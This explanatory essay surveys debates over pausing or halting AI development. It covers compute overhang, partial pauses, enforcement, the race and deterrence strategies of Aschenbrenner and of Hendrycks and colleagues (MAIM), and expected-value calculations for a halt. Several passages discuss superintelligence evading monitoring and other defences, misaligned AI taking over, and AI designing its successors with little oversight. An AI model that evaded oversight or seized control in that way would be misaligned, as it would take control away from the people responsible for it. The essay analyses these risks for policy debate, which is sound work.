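The size of the sudden jump at the end of a pause would depend on the kind of pause. Under a cap on run size, companies could keep training models up to the limit, and those models would get better as methods improved. The 27-fold gain from better methods would come during the pause, and only the 125-fold gain in computing would arrive suddenly at the end. A ban on training any new frontier model would hold back both gains.

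Governments could also raise the cap gradually. If the cap rose tenfold a year while the largest training run developers could afford grew fivefold, the gap would halve each year and close in about seven years. Until then, legal training runs would grow tenfold a year rather than fivefold, as they would have without a pause, which is why Belrose says a gradual exit can't fully solve the problem. If the cap rose only fivefold a year, development would follow its old course three years late, with no catch-up, but governments would have to enforce the cap indefinitely.

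These sums depend on companies continuing to buy chips they aren't allowed to use fully. David Manheim, who opened the 2023 debate, thought companies would keep building if they were confident a pause would last only six months, but would invest less if they feared that a regulator might never approve their next model. Leicht expects a ban on new data centres to crash the AI market. Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, also treat such a ban as a pause on AI itself. If investment did collapse, far fewer unused chips would pile up, so Leicht's prediction weakens Belrose's.

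Writers also disagree about how much a jump matters. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden progress, because a new system could then be far smarter than people and every AI they trust to help supervise it. But the LessWrong post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that AI development without people will speed up progress far more than any overhang would. If so, progress would not be gradual without a pause either. The overhang argument is strongest if progress would otherwise be steady, which has become harder to expect since AI began doing much of the research.

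### A pause that covers only some developers, or ends early

If only some Western countries paused, Belrose expects the least careful researchers to join companies elsewhere, many of them working remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computing abroad. Other governments would see a chance to overtake the paused countries and spend more on AI. In the paused countries, companies would look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer weights than a regulated one but using them more efficiently. Safety researchers might need official permission for experiments that could also make AI more capable.

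Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. This might mean less public oversight, more attention to destructive uses and a greater danger that a small group would use AI to seize power.

Leicht thinks a pause would most likely be partial because of who would have to vote for it. People worried about extinction are a small part of the opposition to AI compared with those worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. If sponsors had to compromise, they might keep the ban on data centres and drop the export controls or the limits on what companies do internally. Legislators would also want a victory before an election, while a treaty could take years. He thinks one country outside the agreement would be enough to attract the chips, money and talent.

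Leicht also thinks the present situation is unusually good because several private companies lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and developers have few unused chips. He fears that a pause would lose these advantages. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replied that a pause is meant to buy time, not to start again. Leicht conceded that he hadn't developed the point well, but said the industry's finances probably wouldn't survive a pause. He argued that developers who knew advanced AI was possible would then look for ways to build it with less computing power, where governments would have less control.

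Leicht's critic also expected the American national security establishment to oppose a pause by the United States alone, leading a president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht thought this required officials strong enough to delay a popular law but not to kill it, which does seem unlikely. A commenter noted that the data centre bill already restricted exports, quoting text that would ban selling advanced American AI chips to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. Leicht had considered the ban inadequate because supply chains can move and other countries already have chips.

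Some campaigners for a halt don't mind who leads AI development. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) that he didn't expect a better future if the most responsible companies built AGI first. He thought a voluntary halt by the current leaders might give the world years to negotiate an enforceable one. Anyone who thinks a careful developer has a real chance of success should worry much more about losing the lead. Such a developer could still take a surgical pause, but it would have to know how long its lead was.

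A call for a pause can avoid the danger of stopping alone by applying only if others stop too. Protesters who marched between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 asked the head of every major laboratory to promise a pause if all the others credibly paused too (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Alexander proposed a similar condition for governments, which could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough countries joined. Governments would still have to check whether the others had stopped.

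Even a pause that every major developer joined at the start might end early. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, another participant in the debate, told Alexander that the United States might end a pause when it saw China catching up, and that companies would then use the backlog they had been expected never to use.

Manheim, who wants long-term international limits, told Bensinger in 2023 that he didn't see how a pause of six months or two years would help, since companies could put everything they had learned in the meantime into larger models once it ended. Bensinger answered that if dangerous AI was three years away, nobody would solve alignment in time whether progress was smooth or sudden, so even six more months in which governments might act were worth having.

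Manheim replied that this depends on how hopeless the situation is. Suppose people have three years before dangerous AI arrives and a 50% chance of learning to control it. After a two-year pause, progress might catch up so quickly that dangerous AI arrives 18 months later. People would gain six months, but if the sudden progress cut their chance of success to 10%, the pause would have done great harm. He doubted that governments would act again in time, since they usually take years and a pause would produce little new evidence of danger.

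The two men disagreed less about the effects of a lapsed pause than about how much people would lose by it. A lapse could be a disaster if the chance of success is 50%, but someone who thinks the chance is close to zero has almost nothing to lose.

### If no disaster follows

Bostrom describes two ways campaigners could lose public support. If governments pause too early, people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help. If nobody listens to the campaigners and no catastrophe follows, people might stop believing them. A pause that prevented a disaster would also look much like an unnecessary one to anyone judging by results.

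The March 2023 letter is a partial test of the second possibility. The laboratories did not pause and no catastrophe followed, but support for restrictions grew, and by September 2026 legislators had introduced bills to ban superintelligence in Washington and London. A pause in 2023 might have damaged trust more than the ignored letter did. According to Amodei, researchers could not have used the time well, and the public might be less patient now if it had already accepted one wasted pause.

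Leicht worries that campaigning for a pause could itself backfire. He argues that a radical demand makes a moderate one look reasonable, as activists often hope, only if moderates share the radicals' aims, whereas moderate Democrats called the data centre bill "idiocy" within hours. Other politicians might condemn a pause just to show that they aren't against technology. If moderates borrowed anything from the campaign, it would probably be the concern about jobs, not extinction.

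*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* faults Leicht for assuming that politics will stay as it was in the spring of 2026, when AI was already gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue. Later events somewhat support this criticism. Within months, companies began calling for pacing, a gentler demand based on many of the same fears. But the attack on Hugging Face probably influenced them more than the pause campaign did, and Amodei presented his plan as an alternative to a pause, much as Leicht had predicted moderates would.

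### The enforcing authority, and a pause that never ends

A limit on computing becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $100 million when a treaty takes effect. If training methods still became 3 times as efficient each year and chips became 16 times as cost-effective over ten years, training the same model would then cost about $100. If governments froze chip technology and slowed the gains in training efficiency to 1.5 times a year, it would cost about $1.7 million after ten years.

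Governments would therefore have to control research as well as chips, or monitor more and more people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this when they propose banning the publication of better AI methods. Alexander pictured regulators restricting computers to ever older models until only punch cards were left. Belrose considers a worldwide authority with these powers an existential danger in itself, because nobody outside it could remove it if it became a tyranny. She also fears that countries in a pause might go to war to stop those outside it, and Yudkowsky's willingness to destroy data centres gives her some reason for that fear.

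Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't obey them, and people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban when it reached their laptops and gaming computers. Manheim pointed out in the 2023 debate that governments had restricted ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning without creating a tyranny. But those bans are easier to keep, because a country gains little by secretly making small amounts of a banned refrigerant, whereas Belrose expects a country that secretly builds AGI to gain enormous economic and military advantages. A failed treaty still seems much more likely than a world police state, since governments tend to relax rules that lose them support.

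Even without a dictatorship, a pause could last far longer than intended. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI raised this in the debate, pointing out that bans on genetic engineering and on nuclear tests above ground began as temporary measures. Alexander compared this to California, which has nearly banned new housing through rules that nobody designed as a ban. Barnett replied that the comparison understates the difficulty, because a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, while a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train it in Switzerland.

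Some people would welcome a pause with no fixed end. Plan A, a strategy that Rodriguez and Cox summarise from a podcast, would ration computing through tradable permits and let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Alexander thinks the world would lose a great deal from an indefinite pause. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, civilisation had a better than even chance of collapsing or declining badly within a century. He still supported short, well-designed pauses. Bostrom argues that a pause would do harm from the start, because about 170,000 people die every day and successful superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths.

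### Six months or indefinitely

Critics often direct the same list of objections at every kind of pause, but the length matters a great deal.

| Objection | A six-month pause | An indefinite treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lose stronger models to study | Minor, since existing models could occupy them for six months | Grows each year, unless existing models and theory are enough |
| Overhang | About 4 times at the rates above | Very large if the treaty collapses, but much smaller if it also limits chips |
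| Less careful developers catch up | By about six months at most | Depends on who stays out and who cheats |
| The public loses trust | Likely if it ends with nothing to show | A danger throughout, since support must last for decades |
| A dangerous or permanent authority | Minor, unless governments keep extending it | Serious, and worse as training gets cheaper |

The lost research feedback and the danger posed by the enforcing authority are therefore strong objections to an indefinite treaty but hardly apply to a six-month pause. Less careful developers and lost public trust are problems for both. Overhang is a small problem for a six-month pause, and Alexander thought such a pause might change nothing, because companies would need that long to prepare their next large training run.

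The objections are strongest against a pause that lasts several years, covers only one country or a few, has a known end date and doesn't limit chips. It would last long enough for a large overhang to build up and for competitors to catch up, and companies would have strong reasons to keep preparing for its end. Belrose and Leicht both expect politics to produce something like this. A treaty that covered chips and all the main developers would avoid most of these problems, but it would need the strongest enforcement.

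## The case for racing or deterrence

Some people who think superintelligence could be catastrophic doubt that the United States and China would sign or keep a treaty to halt it, and recommend a national strategy instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI, wants the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first and use their lead to make it safe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think such a race would provoke attacks, and want the great powers to deter each other from racing.

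### Superintelligence by 2030

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he forecasts that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He calculates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

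Better methods had been reducing the computing needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. If automated researchers found such improvements ten times as fast, they would make a decade's gains, a factor of about 100,000, in one year. Aschenbrenner says a scale-up of similar size produced the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another such jump, starting from human-level AI, to produce superintelligence, perhaps within a year of AGI and probably by 2030.

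Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more research labour would speed up progress only tenfold, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Automated researchers could use the same chips better by checking their code carefully and skipping experiments whose results they could predict. His friend James Bradbury raised what Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most compelling objection, that academia has tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers who contribute little to progress at the leading companies. This suggests that adding researchers without adding chips may achieve much less than one would expect from the number added. In Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter also thought that Aschenbrenner's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

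### A lead as a safety margin

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first country to have superintelligence could defeat any other. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable those weapons before anyone could launch them. A dictator with superintelligence could also replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, removing the risk of a coup or a popular revolt.

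A lead would also help with safety, because whoever held it could use some of it to slow down. Aschenbrenner suggests that a developer might need to delay by six months during the rapid progress to be surer of its methods. If the United States were two years ahead, it would still lead by 18 months after the delay, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind. At the tenfold pace he forecasts, four months would bring more than three years of ordinary progress, and he doubts that any government would accept falling that far behind.

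He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate would also understand its military value. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither gained much by cheating. A promise to have no warheads would be far more fragile, since a small secret stock could give its owner dominance, and he thinks a halt to AI would be fragile in the same way. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he calls the proposals of people who want an indefinite pause naive and unworkable.

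Aschenbrenner does want an international agreement eventually. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up their own superintelligence projects. The United States would largely write this treaty, and it would come after the most dangerous period, whereas MIRI wants a treaty before that period.

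The plan depends on having a large lead, and Aschenbrenner admits that the United States could easily lose it. Better methods might soon give American companies an advantage equal to having ten or even a hundred times as many chips, but he says their security is so poor that China could steal the methods or the finished model. China is also adding electricity supply much faster. Trying to win may shorten the lead by convincing the other side that it must race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world he describes. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to reach a similar conclusion, that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

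### The government project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It might form a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies, much as it works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site. He doesn't expect it to nationalise the laboratories outright. He compares the change he expects in Washington to March 2020, when the country went from playing down COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks.

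He thinks a start-up can't handle the job, for three main reasons. Only a government could protect the models from an all-out espionage campaign. No chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. And companies competing with each other might not agree to spend their lead on safety. He is confident that the project will happen, but much less confident that it will be run competently.

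The Trump administration has not gone nearly that far. It has ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, although Amodei welcomed its June 2026 executive order as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. It also inherited export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips and chip-making machines.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictatorship armed with AI, but he proposes a coalition of democracies rather than a single government project. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted the coalition to gain at least a temporary advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from adversaries, and then to offer AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition.

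Amodei developed this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million each to weapons research, drone production and intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War marines. Members of the coalition he proposes would share chips and chip-making equipment, tighten controls on selling them to anyone else, and defend each other with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. He would start with established democracies and gradually admit any country willing to meet the coalition's standards, ideally the whole world.

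Unlike Aschenbrenner, who relies on America's constitution and courts to restrain the project, Amodei does not think powerful AI can be safely entrusted entirely to governments or to companies. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. This makes his coalition less likely to produce the tyranny it is meant to prevent, but it does not ensure that the coalition's members can control the AI they build. For that, Amodei relies on testing and, since September, on pacing. The two aims conflict because slowing development uses up the coalition's lead, so he wants chip controls partly to enlarge that lead.

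### Why a race invites sabotage

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that everyone would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulled irreversibly ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from that incentive. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They oppose a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project, as Nusca (2025) reports in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, because they don't believe a rival would let the United States finish one.

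Hendrycks and Adam Khoja explain the scheme more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics. They don't favour a voluntary halt either, since a wary government would probably refuse one unless it could detect and stop cheating. They expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and it might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing an American system.

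Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through superintelligence can expect others to disable its project before it succeeds, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. The threat is meant to deter states from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* also covers keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and the military, so it would allow a good deal of ordinary competition.

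Deterrence works only if a rival can detect an AI project in time, has the means to stop it, can credibly threaten to do so, and has made clear what would provoke it to act.

### Seeing the project in time

Spies and satellites can find large data centres, which cost billions of dollars and give off a lot of heat. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's proponents acknowledge. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published this criticism of his own scheme.

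Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but they blame the race rather than deterrence. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It doesn't show that MAIM would work, since a state that can't see its rival's progress may still strike too early or too late.

Deterrence also depends on rivals having time to act. David Abecassis, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argued that AI systems improving themselves might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are of months to years. If spies needed two months to notice and their government needed another month to decide, there would probably be enough time under Aschenbrenner's forecast of up to a year, but under Abecassis's, superintelligence would arrive before the spies noticed.

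### Being able to stop it

Frontier AI is currently vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres are hard to hide underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and money that a racing developer wants to spend on research.

Developers could eventually make their AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then rest solely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

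Deterrence and racing conflict most sharply over security. Aschenbrenner wants computing clusters cut off from the internet, heavy security around the weights, and data centres protected against sabotage or outright attack. If the United States did this, it would remove much of the vulnerability MAIM relies on. Without these measures, American companies would remain exposed to Chinese sabotage, and thieves could use the same openings. To preserve deterrence, a government would need security that kept out terrorists but not a superpower, and it is hard to imagine an American president defending that policy after a Chinese attack on an American data centre.

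RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A state that can ride out an attack has less reason to panic, and its enemy has less reason to launch one. However, a rival that believes superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance may be more frightened by a project it can't sabotage than by one it can.

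### Being believed

Deterrence also requires a state to expect an attack and to mind it enough to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's (2025) RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that even a credible threat might fail. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on until a rival destroys it, but carrying on leaves some chance of success. Abecassis made much the same point.

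Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's project costs 1 unit and success is worth 100. If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, it should carry on whenever its chance of escaping is above 1%. If it would also lose another 20 units when caught, for example because the attacker cuts off its chip supply, it should carry on only if that chance is above about 17.5%. A heavier penalty deters more, but it also looks more like an act of war.

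Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't stop a state's AI project. Rivals would escalate in small steps, so the state would learn that they were serious before it lost everything. It would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't think a state would, in practice, persist against a robust response. These are reasons to expect a slower and more cautious race, but not the assured malfunction that the name MAIM suggests.

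They compare the policy with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran can't answer an attack with nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and Russia can. A Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that an American president would bomb a data centre near Beijing. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible because a government can deny carrying it out, and Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage deters even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

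Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that preventing it is self-defence. A government would presumably call its enemy's threats coercive and its own self-defence. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents of MAIM wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence will provoke retaliation. Under a mutual scheme, China could give the United States the same warning.

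### Knowing where the line is

Critics complained that nobody had said what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name an "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research and development that is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted. They consider "AGI" too vague a trigger. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

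Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so the handover is harder to date than a cyberattack. OpenAI's research staff already delegate a great deal of work to agents but still have to step in often. A rival's spies would struggle to tell when such a laboratory became fully autonomous, and each government would be inclined to choose a later date for its own companies. In response, Hendrycks and Khoja propose continual talks between governments, and eventually inspections, which would let governments agree on earlier thresholds with more margin.

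In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr puts this kind of agreement at the centre of the strategy. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His approach would still require each government to be convinced that the other is holding back.

### Who could control it

Everyone in this dispute thinks superintelligence would be extremely powerful. They disagree about whether its owner could control it, and so about how much worse it would be if a rival built it.

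| Position | Could the first builder control it? | What a rival's victory would mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Probably, with a comfortable lead | A dictatorship that might never end | Win, then offer terms |
| Amodei | Yes, with enough care and time | Military dominance and permanent repression | Keep democracies ahead |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Perhaps not, if AI designs its successors with little oversight | Domination, or a loss of control that threatens everyone | Deter the attempt |
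| MIRI | No, with anything like present methods | The same extinction as one's own victory | Halt everywhere |

If the winner of the race has an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI, beating the rival matters in four cases out of five, and someone who dreads the rival's rule has a strong reason to race. If the chance is 10%, beating the rival matters in only one case out of ten, because in the other nine the AI takes over no matter which country built it.

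Aschenbrenner is less confident about controlling superintelligence than his strategy requires. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he is optimistic because current methods work better than many people expected and AI could do much of the later research. In case alignment fails, he would add other defences, such as constant monitoring and withholding knowledge of biology from models, but he thinks a true superintelligence could get around almost any of them. He concedes in a footnote that, given the stakes, "muddling through" is in some sense a terrible plan. A reader could share his reasons for not wanting China to win and still conclude from this chapter that nobody should race to build superintelligence.

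Beliefs about control also affect whether governments would cheat on a halt. If Washington and Beijing both believed that no country could control a superintelligence, neither would see a reason to build one in secret. They would be strongly tempted to do so if they agreed with Aschenbrenner. He calls a treaty unrealistic partly because he assumes that governments will share his view of what a country would gain from superintelligence.

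### Threats behind a treaty

MIRI criticises MAIM, but a halt would also depend on detecting secret projects and making believable threats, so doubts about these count against both. Under Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, countries would have to find a secret GPU cluster in a country outside the agreement and be willing to destroy it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* thought that, at a sufficiently abstract level, this wasn't very different from the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

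A treaty would reduce some of these doubts. It would set one limit for everybody in advance, and inspectors could count chips openly, so states wouldn't have to rely on their spies. MIRI's limits on chips and training runs would apply long before AI could do research by itself, which would leave more time to respond and largely avoid Abecassis's objection about speed. But such low limits would cover many harmless projects, and governments would have to be willing to threaten those too.

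Hendrycks and Khoja think threats have to come before any agreement, because governments won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree on the rules first and then enforce them, even against countries that hadn't signed. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, deterrence might lead to an enforceable halt, but only after a period in which nuclear powers threaten each other's data centres without having agreed on what would trigger an attack.

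## Whether a call to halt requires near-certain catastrophe

Critics often say that a halt makes sense only for people who are nearly sure AI will kill everyone. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges presents the case for a ban as the argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so the only rational response is to ban it for a long time or forever. Gyges rejects the premise, and therefore the ban, and thinks AI is dangerous in much the same way as physics or biology, perhaps more so. This objection answers people who argue from near certainty, but it doesn't settle whether someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% also has good reason to want a halt.

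### What people on each side have said

The table lists people who have described the size of the risk in their own words, and what they recommended. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives no number of her own, but she says that about half of surveyed AI researchers were more pessimistic than she was, and that the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

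| Person | Stated risk | Date | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 50% for extinction within ten years | 2026 | Stop training general-purpose systems |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | December 2024 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public accepts it (signed October 2025) |
| Scott Alexander | About 20% | 2023 | Short, well-designed pauses |
| Katja Grace | Near the researchers' median of 5–10% | December 2022 | Tentatively, slow AI down |
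| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No figure, but expected everyone to die | June 2022 | Build an aligned AI able to stop all the others |
| Ajeya Cotra | More likely than not, if companies race and take only basic precautions | July 2022 | Find better training methods and prepare for a possible halt |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Pacing, but no full pause (2026) |
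| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within a decade | 2026 | Pauses triggered by tests (2023) |
| Will MacAskill | 1–10% | 2025 | Many measures at once, including slowing AI that automates its own research |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% from misaligned AI, perhaps 8% from other uses of AI | 2025 | Rejects the choice between a global ban and extinction |

These people are not a representative sample, and their figures cover different outcomes. Still, the critics have noticed a real pattern, since MIRI's leaders give the highest estimates of risk and make the strictest demands. There are clear exceptions, though. Hinton's estimate is no higher than Amodei's, but Hinton signed a call for a prohibition and Amodei rejects a full pause. Yudkowsky already expected catastrophe nine months before he asked governments to stop AI.

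MacAskill remarked that he knows nobody who sees a 10% risk and a moratorium as the only remedy. Hinton is not quite a counterexample, because signing the statement did not commit him to the view that nothing else would help. In a conversation he published under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that agreement on slowing or halting mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had built their book around the strongest claim, so reviewers could fairly attack it.

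The most audible advocates of a halt sound certain partly because someone who supports a halt at a 15% chance of catastrophe is more likely to write a cautious essay that few people read. In *Book Review*, Alexander says that cautious writers and MIRI each believe their own position and think their own way of presenting it is more persuasive. MIRI expects the public to respond to a clear message without hedging. MacAskill worries about the effect of the blunter message. He tried to persuade a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but failed because the donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and thought that was a dumb idea.

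### When a halt lowers the risk

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show what the case for a halt requires besides a high probability of catastrophe. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if development continues, *q* the risk after a halt that holds, *s* the chance that the halt holds, and *b* the risk if it fails. The risk *b* may be higher than *p* because of overhang or less careful developers. Let *c* be the harm from delay, on a scale where 1 means losing everyone.

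With a halt, the overall risk is *sq* + (1 − *s*)*b*. Without one it is *p*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the reduction in risk, and a halt is worthwhile if that reduction is greater than the cost of delay:

*s*(*p* − *q*) − (1 − *s*)(*b* − *p*) > *c*

Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a halt, *p*, is 10%. The halt has a 50% chance of holding, which would cut the risk to 5%, but if it fails the risk rises to 12%. On average, the halt reduces the risk by 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If the harm from delay is equivalent to a 1-percentage-point increase in risk, the halt is worthwhile even though catastrophe is unlikely without it.

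Suppose *p* is 95%, but a successful halt would cut it only to 94% because researchers would learn almost nothing useful during it. The halt has a 10% chance of holding, and failure makes things no worse. The expected reduction in *p* is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, a tenth of the loss from delay. Even a halt that was certain to hold would only offset that loss. Near-certain catastrophe is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a halt.

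Whether a halt is worthwhile depends largely on whether research during it would lower the risk and whether governments would keep to it. In the 10% example, a halt stops being worthwhile if its chance of holding falls below about 43%. At 20%, it would make catastrophe slightly more likely. Two people can agree on *p* and disagree about a halt because one is more confident that governments would keep to a treaty.

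*p* should be the risk under the best policy short of a halt. Comparing a halt only with a reckless race makes the halt look better than it is. If a reckless race carried a 20% risk, and pacing, security and alignment research together could cut it to 10%, a halt would have to improve on 10%. MacAskill makes this kind of objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that present alignment work may not be enough, but asks how anyone can be so confident that it will still fall short once AI helps with the research. Developers might also gain time by restricting misaligned systems or making deals with them.

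Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these measures all share a weakness, since nobody can tell whether a system is safe. If so, adding more of them reduces the risk less than it seems to. But that argument is about how much each policy helps, and someone who put the risk at 30% could accept it as readily as someone who put it at 95%.

### What ten years of delay would cost

At 170,000 deaths a day, some 620 million people die in ten years. Excluding deaths among children born in the meantime, that is about 7% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented most of those deaths, and only people now alive count, then *c* for a ten-year halt is about 0.07. It is a little lower in practice, because those who died during the halt would have lost long lives only if the AI had turned out to be safe. The 1.5-point reduction in the 10% example is far smaller than the roughly 7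 points needed. If a ten-year halt had an even chance of holding and did no harm when it failed, it would have to cut the risk by at least 14 points when it held, so *p* would have to be above 14%.

Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence could increase life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone were as high as 97%. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, he supposes, survivors would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone.

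Few people would act on this rule in their own lives. It implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a 95% chance of dying today for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse even a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In later versions, he gives extra years less value the more of them a person already has. The result also depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, making 60 in all, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

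The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Most advocates of a halt want something in between, so Bostrom's calculations about timing are more useful here. He assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed fraction *g* every year. The best time to launch is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. The waits come out like this:

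| Risk today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the best plan at a 50% risk is to launch immediately, because more people would die during the wait than the research would be expected to save. Waits are also short when progress is rapid, because the research is soon finished. They are longest when the risk is very high and progress is slow, which is roughly the situation MIRI describes. Even then, the formula gives a wait of 31 years rather than a permanent ban.

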